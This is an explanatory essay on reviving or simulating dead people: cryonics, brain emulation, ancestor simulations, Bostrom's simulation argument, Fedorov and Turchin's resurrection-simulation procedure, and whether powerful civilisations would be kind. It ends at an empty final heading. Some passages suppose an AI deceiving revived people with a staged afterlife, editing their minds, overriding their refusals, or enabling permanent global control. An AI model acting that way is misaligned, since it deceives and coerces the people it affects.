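# Why Future Actors Might Revive or Simulate Past People, and How Those People Would Fare

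## How past people might be revived, reconstructed or simulated

Technological resurrection is the idea that science could one day bring back people who have died, or make minds that closely resemble them. In a work published in 1903, the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov proposed gathering the atoms of the dead. In the 1960s, Robert Ettinger argued for cryonics, the practice of storing a body at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can repair it. Newer proposals depend on computing. They include scanning a brain and running it as software, rebuilding a personality from the person's writings and recordings, and simulating a period of history along with the people in it. Nobody can yet do any of this for a human being.

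In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov tried to list every method that current science does not rule out. They ranked the methods by the technology each one needs, from cryonics to an AI that commands the energy of a galaxy or more. They also give a non-technical condition for success, which is that our descendants must want to revive the dead. What those descendants could gain depends on how much of the original person a method recovers, which varies greatly between methods.

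### From a preserved brain to a simulated century

Revival means restoring a person from a preserved body or brain. Cryonics organisations fill the blood vessels with chemicals that stop ice from forming and tearing the cells, then cool the body to around −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A newer method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it. According to Future Timeline (2026), a team associated with the US company Nectome reported in 2026 that a modified form of this method had kept the neurons, membranes and synapses (the junctions between neurons) of pig brains in place. Future Timeline still treats revival as highly speculative. To revive the person, someone would have to repair the brain cell by cell, perhaps with molecular machines, or read its structure and rebuild the mind elsewhere.

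Either plan assumes that a brain still holds the person after its activity stops. Decent evidence supports this. The review *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons chill a patient until the brain's electrical activity ceases, and the patient wakes with long-term memory and personality largely intact. Some avalanche survivors have recovered from a similar state. Short-term memory probably depends on ongoing activity, though, so a revived person might lose memories from shortly before death.

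Neuroscientists are less sure that anyone could read memories out of a preserved brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them and asked them to assume the brain was preserved flawlessly. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%, with very few near the median. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

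An emulation is a digital mind that reproduces how a particular scanned brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation of a brain, which only has to give the same outputs. An emulation has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. To make one, technicians would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron through the stack. The scan destroys the brain and produces a wiring diagram, which can't be run until someone adds the strength of each connection and the behaviour of each cell.

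Simulations of the fruit fly brain still depend partly on guesswork. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head, turned towards smells and fed. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains what researchers can and cannot measure in this kind of work. The map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, shows which cells touch and in how many places. When a Berkeley group turned that map into a working model in 2024, it used software to predict each cell's chemical messenger from the images, and gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure the threshold cell by cell. The model traced a path from sugar-sensing cells to the neuron that extends the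 fly's proboscis. When the researchers tested the model's predictions on live flies, some proved correct and others did not.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Forecasts for a human emulation range from a few decades away, in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, to about 2125, the median answer in the 2024 survey of neuroscientists. The survey's forecast may soon be out of date, because AI-driven tracing has already helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 to roughly $100. A brain can be kept in liquid nitrogen until emulation is possible, so the date matters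 less than whether anyone will still care about reviving the person.

Reconstruction builds a model of a dead person without using their brain, from traces such as writings, recordings, DNA and other people's memories. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. More data would narrow the gap. Turchin and Chernyakov describe people who record their lives continuously and add tests, accounts of their dreams and deliberate self-description. They also describe "sideloading", in which a model of a person learns from contact with them while they are still alive.

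If the aim is to satisfy relatives, it is enough to create a mind that meets their expectations, which is easier than reconstructing the person. The less the relatives remember, the easier it becomes. Turchin and Chernyakov call this immortality-for-others, and it may not benefit the dead person at all.

A historical simulation, or ancestor simulation, models a past period in enough detail that its inhabitants may be conscious. It need not contain anyone who really lived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the idea famous, allowed for simulations of people who only resemble the simulators' ancestors. The simulation can also be incomplete. In Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), the simulators leave out the inside of the Earth, fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look, and edit the brain of anyone who notices a mistake.

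A resurrection simulation is a historical simulation meant to recover the minds of the dead and give them further life. Turchin and Chernyakov propose simulating a child from the dead person's DNA, letting it develop under the conditions the original had, and correcting the simulation against whatever records exist. They expect this to work well for people who died in the 21st century and worse for those who died earlier, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with distance. For a medieval peasant, the simulation would presumably produce a plausible peasant of the period rather than the particular person who lived. Their classification also includes stranger methods, such as generating minds at random and trusting that every possible person appears somewhere in a large enough universe. Those methods rely on physical or metaphysical assumptions that nobody can currently check.

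### Who might do it

Turchin and Chernyakov name four parties that might want past people revived. The first is a friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants everybody back because it judges this to be good. The second is an AI that wants them as a means to something else, such as an accurate model of its own history. The other two are relatives and the dead themselves, who can't act but can leave instructions. If humanity has no future of its own, they name curious aliens and hostile AI as the candidates.

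Companies and states might also revive or simulate past people. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents widely expected companies to lead production in the first decade, ahead of governments and universities. This is weak evidence about simulating the dead, since respondents were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system. But it suggests that the people who want someone back may often not be the ones who control the hardware. For example, a granddaughter might want her grandfather back, but a company would run the simulation.

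The number of such parties also matters. If one power controls a whole civilisation and has no rival (a singleton), its motives alone determine which simulations are run and what happens inside them. Otherwise, many simulators each make these decisions, with a range of motives.

### Two assumptions

Most of the subject depends on two claims that philosophers dispute. They can fail separately.

One assumption is that a digital mind can be conscious. Bostrom assumes a fairly modest version of this, that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, such as down to individual synapses. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a median 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, and thought brain simulations were the most likely kind to have experiences. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey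 probably attracted people already inclined to believe this. People also disagree about what has to be replicated. The research roadmap *Biostasis* contrasts two views. On one, it is enough to replicate the right relations between inputs and outputs of the brain's components. On the other, the hardware itself must have the same causal interactions as the biological brain, which might require chips built like neurons.

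If no digital mind can be conscious, a simulated person could not fare well or badly. A program could behave exactly like somebody's father without experiencing anything. People might still make such programs, and a grieving son might want one, but how it was treated would matter only to him. This would not rule out biological revival. It might not rule out some digital methods either, because, as Turchin and Chernyakov point out, a future technology could use the recorded information to rebuild living neurons and set them up as they were in the original brain.

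The other claim is that a good enough copy counts as the person. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish two meanings of "identity". Informational identity is the similarity between two minds, which comes in degrees and could in principle be measured. Observer identity concerns whether my exact copy will be me, which no measurement can settle. Someone who thinks the copy will not be them must believe that a person consists of something besides information, such as a soul or an unbroken stream of consciousness. Academic philosophers are split on a closely related question, whether a traveller would survive a teletransporter that rebuilds the body out of new matter.

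If a copy does not count as the original person surviving, someone who signs up for preservation in the hope of being emulated gains nothing from it and has nothing to fear for themselves. Repairing the original brain might still count as survival. The moral question of how to treat the copy would remain, because it would wake up with a lifetime of memories and could be happy or miserable. Someone who has lived in a simulation from birth is in a different position, since they do not see themselves as anyone's copy and have only that life to care about.

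### Bostrom's three options

Bostrom's 2003 argument connects all this to our own situation. He considers "posthuman" civilisations, which have acquired most of the technology that physical law permits, and writes

$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_p\, f_I\, N_I}{f_p\, f_I\, N_I + 1}$$

Here $f_p$ is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to become posthuman, $f_I$ is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations and able to do so, and $N_I$ is the average number of simulations an interested civilisation runs. The 1 in the denominator stands for the original, unsimulated history. The result, $f_{\text{sim}}$, is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.

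In an invented example, one civilisation in ten survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested in running simulations, and each of those runs a million. There would then be a thousand simulated histories for every original one, and about 99.9% of people like us would be simulated. With the other numbers fixed, the share would drop to half if only one surviving civilisation in 100,000 were interested.

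So if $N_I$ is enormous, at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage, almost none of those that do run a significant number of ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in one. Bostrom adds that people who know what fraction of those with experiences like ours are simulated, and have no evidence about which group they belong to, should have exactly that degree of confidence that they are simulated. He doesn't claim to know which option is true and suggests giving the three roughly equal credence.

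The middle option, that capable civilisations run few such simulations, depends on their motives, because on Bostrom's figures they would have ample computing power. A single computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. For the option to hold, virtually every posthuman civilisation must either have nobody with both the means and the desire to run such simulations, or reliably stop those who do. Bostrom suggests that these civilisations might prohibit the simulations on moral grounds or lose the desire to run them.

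Motives also affect $N_I$, a point he passes over quickly. He takes $N_I$ to be huge because the computing power is huge, but computing power only limits how many simulations a civilisation could run. How many it would run also depends on what it wants from them. A civilisation that wanted a single faithful record of its past would run one simulation and stop, while one that wanted statistics might run billions.

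### Motive and treatment

How simulated people fare would depend only partly on whether their simulators are kind or selfish. Karnofsky observes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that whoever controls a digital person's environment could have almost unlimited control over the person. That controller could abolish hunger, disease and violence, but could also force copies to work, experiment on them, or reset a whole community to an earlier state whenever it changed in a way the controller disliked. Even a well-meaning controller may use these powers badly.

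Turchin and Chernyakov describe how resurrectors could raise a dead person's clone in a staged replica of the past, as in the film *The Truman Show*, to get back someone very like the original. They might do this out of love, but they would be imprisoning and deceiving a human being. By contrast, a company that bills a family every year for a revived grandmother has a commercial reason to keep her comfortable, at least for as long as the family pays.

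The following four questions are not taken from any particular author and serve only to distinguish and compare very different motives. Does the motive require this particular person, or would any mind do? How many minds are created? How long do they live? How are they treated?

The most important question for anyone who hopes to come back is whether a future actor would need them in particular. A person-specific motive is a reason that only this past person can satisfy, such as love for them or a wish to punish them. A substitutable use is one that another mind, or a program with no experience, would serve equally well, so it gives anyone little reason to look for a particular preserved brain.

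Suppose a widow wants her husband back, and a historian wants to know how an epidemic spread through her husband's town. The widow needs her husband in particular, so she creates one mind, hopes it will last at least as long as she does, and probably treats it well. The historian can use any plausible townspeople. Although the historian wishes none of them any harm, simulating the epidemic a thousand times in a town of 10,000 would create ten million people, each existing for perhaps a few months, and many would die of the disease.

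## Bringing people back out of love, duty or justice

A widow who misses her husband has a reason to revive him, but almost none of the roughly hundred billion people who have lived are remembered by anyone alive. Future people could revive more than a few of the recently dead out of love, duty or justice only if these motives also gave them a reason to revive strangers, and several writers have argued that they do.

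### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, believed that humanity had one "common task", to abolish death and physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. Young (2013), in *Russian Thought Lecture 9 Nikolai Fedorov and the Utopia of the Resurrected*, stresses that he meant this literally. In 1878 Dostoevsky wrote to one of Fedorov's followers to ask whether the dead would return in actual bodies, and the answer was yes. Fedorov also thought people would have to do the work themselves, using every science from biology to rocketry, because waiting for a miracle would mean shirking their responsibilities.

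One of Fedorov's arguments starts from love. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* explains it, one citizen or team member can replace another, but nobody can replace a person we love, and a memory of a dead parent is not the parent. Anyone who loves their forebears grieves for them, and Fedorov held that this grief requires us to bring them back to life. That last step is open to doubt, since plenty of people grieve and then accept the loss, though it's hard to know how many would if they had an alternative.

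Fedorov extended this love to strangers in two ways. First, according to e-flux's *Stephen Van Trees and Boris Groys on Nikolai Fedorov and Russian Cosmism*, he wanted each generation to revive the one before it until all the dead were back. People would then need to love only their own parents. Second, he claimed a direct kinship with everybody. In a passage translated in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Non-Mormons on Transfiguration and Resurrection*, each person is to realise that he is "a son of all the deceased fathers". This is far more demanding, because someone would have to feel about a farmer who died 4,000 years ago as they feel about their own father.

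Ordinary family feeling may not be strong enough even for the relay. Dobieszewski (2012) notes in *Nikolai Fyodorov* that children's sense of duty to their fathers is mixed with disappointment, because the fathers died and left them unprotected. He thinks the motive would probably fail without the example of God as a perfect father. Fedorov, a Christian, could rely on that example, but a secular civilisation would need something else to sustain the motive.

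Justice might give future people a reason to revive strangers. In *Genealogy of Humanity*, Groys (2018) reads Fedorov as objecting to 19th-century theories of progress, in which future generations would enjoy a utopia that excluded everyone who had already died. Fedorov saw this as the living exploiting the dead. He wrote that the truly human task was "saving the victims of progress", as Chepurin and Dubilet (2023) translate him in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*. People can owe this kind of debt to strangers without loving them. The argument applies better to a medieval labourer who drained a marsh than to a child who died at two and built nothing.

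That child would have high priority under a related proposal, which is to repair lives that went badly. Future people would give those who were murdered, enslaved or struck down early a second life good enough to make up for the first. But compensation has to go to the person who suffered. If a copy is someone else, recreating a murdered child compensates nobody, even if the copy is happy. Accuracy therefore matters more here than it does to relatives, who might be content with a convincing imitation. Yet infants, slaves and the very poor usually left the fewest traces. A reviver with little information might make thousands of plausible versions of one victim in the hope that one came close, and nearly all of them would be new people with no injury to repair.

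### Does the chain reach everyone?

In *You Only Live Twice*, the Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin gives a modern version of the relay. He argues that if we revive one person, she will be lonely, and she will have the same obligations to her parents and other dead relatives that we had to her. So we should revive them too, and then the people they miss. Turchin concludes by induction that everyone who has ever lived should return, and maybe even animals.

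The argument is stronger than it looks because it doesn't require anyone today to love a particular woman who died in the year 1000. Her daughter, who loved her, would be brought back first and could ask for her. Each person brought back could do the same for the people they loved. A cold family need not break the chain, because people have spouses, children and friends as well as parents. If five people were close to a dead woman, and each independently had an even chance of asking for her, the chance that nobody asked would be about 3%.

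But asking for someone is not enough to bring them back, because the request goes to whoever controls the computers, and that person's sympathy may not extend to everyone. Jacob Cannell's 2012 post *Resurrection through simulation*, which Turchin credits with outlining the idea of a resurrection simulation, suggests that people value themselves most, then family, then past contacts, then their wider group, then anyone vaguely similar. Cannell infers that future people would create or recreate others in roughly that order. He offers no data for this ranking, though it seems about right for most people.

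Suppose, for illustration, that a controller's willingness to grant requests falls by a tenth with each generation. It drops below half its starting level after seven generations, or about 175 years, and below a billionth after some 200 generations, which takes the chain back to the invention of writing. The decline might be much slower for a controller who cared mainly about keeping the revived happy. If each revived person received computing power to spend on their own dead, the controller's feelings would hardly matter and the chain could extend back many generations. Its length therefore depends heavily on whether the revived get property and rights or can only make requests.

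If a man lived long enough ago, an AI reconstructing him would lack information and have to guess some of his memories of his mother. The woman he missed might never have existed, and a plausible mother would satisfy him as well as the real one. The motive could then be fulfilled without bringing back any particular dead person, even though everyone involved was sincere.

The chain is weaker as an argument about duty. If I owe my mother something and she owes her mother something, it doesn't follow that I owe my grandmother the same thing. Someone who revives a person does take on responsibility for her, much as a parent does for a child, and if she can't be happy without her mother, that is a reason to revive the mother. But new friends, or time, might also make her happy, and would take fewer resources than reviving the whole human past. A duty to strangers needs independent support, such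 as Fedorov's debt to the victims of progress or a religious belief. Some people do hold such beliefs. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* relates Turchin's proposal to Mormon transhumanists' hopes of redeeming the dead through technology. He presented the proposal at the association's 2019 conference, which had that theme.

### If resurrection costs almost nothing

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1989 that very weak motives might be enough to bring people back. He imagined a universe that stops expanding and collapses towards a final state he called the Omega Point. In his model, the computing power available to life grows without limit as the end approaches, so reviving all of humanity and looking after everyone forever would eventually take a tiny share of it. Tipler estimated that the human genome could code for about $10^{10^6}$ different people and that each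 brain could hold any of $2^{10^{15}}$ sets of memories. Because both numbers are finite, life near the Omega Point could simulate every combination, and so revive even people whose records had been lost.

He gave several reasons to expect that it would. Life that survived so long would have to seek total knowledge, which would include knowledge of every past life. It would also have to cooperate closely, and cooperation tends to go with altruism. Doing good would take only slightly more resources than doing evil, so he thought we could reasonably count on good, especially from a being that was basically good. He admitted that the dead could not offer anything in return or insist on being brought back.

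Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes the collapse this cosmology depends on look unlikely. The point about computing power could still hold without a collapse, though. By Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized computer could give everyone who ever lived about a million further lifetimes in one second. That estimate leaves out the computing power needed to work out who the dead were, which might be much greater.

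When reviving people takes few resources, even a weak motive could be enough, including a bad one. A civilisation that cared about the dead a billionth as much as it cared about itself might revive them, but so might one with a faint curiosity or a faint grudge. Tipler's appeal to knowledge has another weakness. A being that wanted to know everything about the past would have a reason to rerun my life up to my death, but not to let me live on afterwards. If it simulated every possible person, nearly all of them would be people who had never existed, and many would have horrible lives. Only the altruism in his argument favours an afterlife, and that part relies mostly on the Omega Point being good.

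### Why not create new people instead?

The main objection to reviving people for these reasons is that the same resources could support new, happy people. In Turchin's statement of the objection, a resurrection simulation would add to the total amount of suffering and use a lot of resources, and the people it produced would be badly adapted to their new world and need extensive rehabilitation. So a utilitarian should create healthy new people instead. Abundant computing power doesn't answer this objection, because a computer that could give the dead a million more lifetimes could give those lifetimes to somebody else.

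Turchin replies that we care for disabled and terminally ill people even though it would be much cheaper to pay surrogate mothers to bear healthy children. We do this partly because people have strong bonds with those who are already alive.

This reply shows that most people don't try to maximise the total happiness of whoever exists. But a sick woman exists now and suffers if her doctors abandon her, while a medieval peasant doesn't suffer if nobody reconstructs him. The comparison works much better for someone with a preserved brain, who resembles a patient whose treatment is on hold. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, interviewed by Mojtahedi (2025) in *I like being alive, and I’d like to stay that way!*, summed up his 2024 book *The Future Loves You* as a case for offering preservation to the terminally ill. Even so, revival would not be automatic. The book's publisher, Penguin,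 describes preservation as enabling future generations to "choose to revive us".

The strength of the objection depends on who is choosing. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness has no special reason to revive anybody, since a revived person's happiness counts the same as a new person's and probably takes more resources to produce. They would probably not make ordinary humans at all if some other kind of mind were happier per unit of computing. Someone who thinks we should make people happy, but sees no value in making extra happy people, would instead favor the dead over new people. On this view, we might still owe a benefit to a dead person, who has already lived, but we owe nothing to a person who will never exist. Fedorov went further. He wanted births to stop once the dead were back, and thought humanity should redirect the energy it puts into producing new generations toward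 recovering the old ones.

The objection barely applies to the widow, because she isn't trying to improve the universe and would not accept a happier stranger in place of her husband. It is a serious problem for the idea that an impartially benevolent AI would bring everyone back, but much less of one for revival by people who miss someone. However, such people would revive only a small fraction of the dead unless the chain works.

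### Rerunning history to save the dead

A kind project could still do a great deal of harm. Turchin sets out a resurrection simulation in six steps:

1. An AI collects all available data about the past, including brain scans, videos, documents and DNA recovered by archaeologists. It chooses a starting date, perhaps the invention of writing around 3000 BC or perhaps the early 20th century, when records are better.
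2. It runs human history from that date. It may steer towards known events (Homer has to write the *Iliad*) or work backwards from known outcomes. For people who left almost no trace, it uses background characters like those in a video game, or generates someone at random.
3. Whenever a person dies in the simulation, it records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and fills in only their after-effects.
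5. At the end of the run it has approximate models of most people who ever lived, as they were when they died.
6. It moves these minds into a second simulation, an afterlife, which may at first look like the one their religion promised. There it gradually explains what has happened and improves their minds so that they can cope with the new world.

Turchin wants to simulate everyone partly because it is more efficient. To rerun one woman's life, the AI must also simulate the hundreds or thousands of people she dealt with. If it is reviving all of them, that work isn't wasted, and each piece of evidence helps reconstruct many minds at once. For example, everyone in a town would have known about its tower. A son who used this method out of love, to recover only his mother, might also bring thousands of other conscious people into existence, and he would have no particular reason to give them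 an afterlife. Cannell expects that many of them would be brought along with her, but the son could instead switch them off.

Unsuccessful attempts would raise the number further. If the simulated Homer dies of a fever at ten, the AI has to go back and try again, and everyone in the abandoned version has already lived part of a life. The six steps include no provision for these people. Turchin does discuss errors in another method, which generates minds at random, and warns that any real person has far more possible damaged copies than accurate ones. To avoid this, he proposes starting from a general model of a healthy human mind and randomizing life events that the records leave open. He hopes cooperation between universes would then ensure that each version who really lived is revived somewhere.

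The suffering in a successful run is harder to avoid. Turchin would switch off a person's experience when pain rises above a threshold and approximate its effects on them. Someone who burned to death would wake up remembering agony that nobody felt during the run. But he would set the threshold at a level most people never reach, so that switching off experience would leave most people's identities unchanged. A woman who died slowly of cancer would presumably go through most of it again, along with the bereavements and ordinary misery of the rest of her life.

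Turchin recognizes that the threshold can't simply be lowered. If the AI could work out how an experience changes someone without running the experience, it could do the same for every other experience and would not need to rerun history. So he accepts that an exact copy of a person has to live through all their suffering again, and that skipping some of it makes the copy less exact. He gives the example of someone who lies awake all night with toothache and then decides whether to pay for an implant. The AI could simulate the night and see what the person decides, or skip it and choose an answer at random. Skipping one night probably does little damage, but skipping every bad night would produce a different person, though perhaps the family wouldn't notice.

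Cannell thinks the suffering is worth it, since a finite amount of pain is small compared with an afterlife of tremendous joy. He adds that very few people would rather not exist than suffer as they do, because evolution weeds out those who would. But if evolution makes people cling to life whether or not their lives are good, their clinging to it is weak evidence that their lives are good. Someone can also be glad to be alive and still refuse to live the same life again.

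In Turchin's procedure, nobody enters the afterlife until the run is over. If the project lost its funding or its sponsors changed their minds before then, it would have repeated thousands of years of human misery without giving anyone an afterlife. Moving each person there as soon as they died would reduce this risk, but it might make mistakes about them harder to correct later.

Someone with a well-preserved brain could avoid most of this, because a scan would show how their life turned out and nobody would need to rerun it for their sake. Their life might still be rerun for someone else's sake, however. Cannell expects scanned brains to be among the main evidence that a simulation has to match. If a preserved man's mother was buried in the ordinary way, an AI reconstructing her would also have to simulate her son, who might then live through his childhood a second time. Cannell suggests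 that simulators could reuse the computing resources when such a person dies in the simulation, since the scan already contains everything unique about them. No information would be lost, but the simulated son would have lived a whole life and might receive nothing in return.

Turchin intends the religious afterlife as a gentle introduction, but it involves deceiving people about where they are, and some of them died expecting hell. Their hosts would also decide when to tell them the truth and how to change their minds. Groys sees this kind of power in Fedorov's project, and compares the revived to works of art in a museum, which don't choose their curator. Chepurin and Dubilet reject this reading, since Fedorov was defending the dead against the living and wrote that a society which needs surveillance and coercion has not grown up. They may well be right about what Fedorov wanted, but whoever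 ran a resurrection simulation would have the curator's power regardless of their intentions, and the people inside could not remove them.

### People who did not want to return

Some people would refuse to be revived or simulated if asked, and a person who wakes up to find that someone ignored her instructions can object. One view is that reviving the dead can't wrong them. In a discussion of AI imitations of dead people, the Prindle Institute notes that if we have no desires after death, theories that base harm on pleasure or on satisfied desires can't explain why such an imitation would be wrong. That may be correct for a chatbot, but a revived person has desires again.

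Turchin makes several suggestions for such cases, and they are hard to reconcile. If an AI generates minds at random, he says it should not create any that would prefer not to be resurrected. For people who asked never to be simulated, he suggests substituting background characters wherever they appear in other people's lives. He expects that most people who killed themselves could be helped by removing the causes, such as humiliation or intense pain. In extreme cases, he would split the person in two and switch off the half that wanted to die. The remaining half would no doubt be glad to be alive, but only because the reviver had switched off the half that objected.

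Turchin also argues that refusing revival is self-defeating, because if kind revivers respect a refusal and hostile ones don't, a larger share of the person's copies will be in hostile hands. He concludes that revivers should probably not take refusals literally, and should ask what the person would have wanted if they had known this. But the share is misleading. Suppose hostile AIs would make one copy of someone whether or not she agreed to revival. If she agreed, kind AIs might add nine happy copies, but the one in hostile hands would be just as badly off. She may reasonably care about how many of her copies suffer, not what fraction. Turchin further proposes that kind AIs could rescue copies in hostile hands by outnumbering them with their own, but this depends on disputed ideas about identity. Asking what a better-informed person would have wanted also lets a reviver override almost any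 refusal, since the reviver could always say that the person would have agreed.

Most of the dead left no instructions about revival because the question never occurred to them. The best policy for them might be to revive them first and ask afterwards, with a real option to die again. They could then reverse a mistaken revival, whereas they could not object to being wrongly left dead. This works reasonably well for someone restored from a preserved brain, who usually signed up for it. It works badly in a resurrection simulation, because someone who would have refused has already relived their whole life by the time anyone can ask them.

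## Whether civilisations able to do this would be kind

Turchin's rules for people who refuse revival, his pain threshold and his proposed afterlife protect people only if whoever controls the computers chooses to implement them. Some writers think there are general reasons to expect kindness from anyone with that much power. One argument is that unkind civilisations destroy themselves before they gain it. Another is that simulators have a selfish reason to treat people well, because they may be living in a simulation themselves.

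### The survival filter

People who search for alien life have long debated whether advanced civilisations would be kind. Stephen Hawking warned that broadcasting our position could bring disaster, as contact with stronger societies often has on Earth. According to HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI*, the astronomer Jill Tarter answered that a society advanced enough to get here would be nice. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, discuss the argument behind such answers, that aliens who still exist must have given up war long ago or they would have destroyed themselves. Cooper calls this logic faulty. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, noticed that many discussions of contact assume whichever scenario matches the author's hopes and fears, which could easily happen in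 discussions of simulators too.

The most developed version of this argument comes from Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher and technologist who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association. It is part of his New God Argument, which tries to show that anyone who trusts in a superhuman future for humanity should also trust that something like God exists. In *The New God Argument Begins*, Bradford, West and Cannon (2008) traced weapons from the spear to the nuclear bomb and argued that our power to destroy has grown faster than our power to defend. A police vest stops some bullets, but nobody has found any protection from a nuclear explosion. They imagined a weapon that could destroy the planet and cost a few dollars. If people were no kinder than they are now, somebody would use it, so a civilisation that survived such technology has probably become kinder than ours.

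Cannon has rewritten this part of the argument more than any other. Cannon (2010), in *New God Argument Version 2.0*, kept the claim about destruction and defence and dropped two companion arguments. Cannon (2015), in *New God Argument (Version 3.2)*, added that the destructive capacity had to be decentralised, meaning that many different hands hold it. A later version replaced destructive capacity with power in general. In July 2026, Cannon's *New God Argument Version 4.0* set out what he now calls the Compassion Argument:

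1. We probably will not go extinct before we become a superhuman civilisation (the Courage Assumption).
2. At least one of the following is true: we probably will go extinct first, or we probably will centralise power once we are superhuman, or superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are (the Alignment Argument).
3. As a superhuman civilisation, we probably will decentralise power (the Decentralisation Assumption).
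4. Therefore superhuman civilisations probably would be more compassionate than we are.

The 2008 talk listed three ways a civilisation could survive its own technology: stop building more destructive weapons, improve its defences, or become kinder. Version 4.0 adds a fourth, centralising power. A singleton need not fear what its subjects might build, because it can stop them. Cannon sets this case aside with his third premise, so his argument does not cover how a singleton would behave.

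He thinks we may have practical or moral reasons to trust that the first and third premises are true, and even to make them true, but he doesn't present them as forecasts either. That may be a good attitude towards one's own civilisation. But someone wondering who might one day control their preserved brain needs to know how likely a kind future is, and trusting in one isn't evidence that it will happen.

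The argument depends mainly on its second premise, and the wording of that premise causes trouble. Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, analysed a 2022 version that still referred to destructive capacity but had nearly the same logic. Cannon's conclusion follows only if "this will probably happen" rules out "this will probably not happen". Wójtowicz points out that this requires "probably" to mean more than 50%. He cites a survey in which most people took the word to mean 75% to 80%, but answers ranged from 45% to 85%. If a 45% chance is enough, an event and its opposite can both be probable, and the inference fails. Cannon (2025), in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, accepts that "probably" means more than 50% and sees no problem with it.

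A problem remains if decentralisation makes kindness likely but not certain. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 60% chance of decentralising its power, and three-quarters of decentralised civilisations are kinder than ours. Each step is probable, but the chance that it is both decentralised and kinder than ours is only 45%. If few centralised civilisations are kinder than ours, Cannon's second premise is false, even though decentralisation makes kindness much more likely.

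### Putting numbers on the filter

Bayes' rule gives the share of survivors that are kind:

$$P(\text{kind} \mid \text{survived}) = \frac{k\,s_k}{k\,s_k + (1-k)\,s_u}$$

Here $k$ is the share of civilisations that are kind when they first acquire dangerous technology, $s_k$ is the fraction of kind ones that survive it, and $s_u$ is the fraction of the others that do. Nobody knows these values, so the ones below are invented. Suppose 30% of civilisations are kind, and half of those survive, while 5% of the others do. Out of 1,000 civilisations, 150 kind ones and 35 others survive, so the kind share rises from 30% of all civilisations to 81% of survivors.

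Now suppose that central control of some unkind civilisations raises the survival rate of the whole unkind group to 40%. There are then 280 unkind survivors and still 150 kind ones, so the kind share of survivors falls to 35%. With the other figures fixed, kind civilisations are a majority of survivors only if fewer than about 21% of unkind ones survive.

Modest assumptions are enough to produce a figure of 40%. It would result if just under half of the unkind civilisations centralised, 80% of those survived, and 5% of the rest did. Unkind centralised powers would then make up about 61% of all survivors, so the filter would mainly have selected for control. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) thinks that current or near-future AI may make permanent, worldwide control feasible for the first time, for example by suppressing dissent automatically.

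On the other hand, centralised powers may struggle to reach this stage. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* summarises science fiction writer David Brin's suggestion that feudalism and other strict hierarchies held back science for much of human history, and that an open society may be what allows humans to reach the stars. Cannon (2013) similarly argues in *Evil Gods will rise and fall they must* that unkind posthumans would not have survived their own technology. If tyrannies stagnate or collapse, the 5% figure might be about right. But a tyranny could take over discoveries made by an open society, so Brin's point is less reassuring than it first appears.

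Survival may also depend on things other than kindness. The nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another at least partly out of fear. A civilisation spread across many stars might survive no matter how badly its members behaved, since no single weapon could reach them all.

*New God Argument Challenges* (2010), by a Mormon critic who blogs as Vblogger, objects that Cannon's argument has no realistic mechanism for separating the kind from the unkind. Vblogger argues that humanity has never managed to reserve power for good people, and that Hitler had far more technology than Mother Teresa. Bradford replied in the comments that a powerful group without charity will destroy itself. This mechanism works only on groups that can't escape the damage they do. A cruel minority could live for a very long time inside a civilisation that was kind on average.

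### Peace among equals

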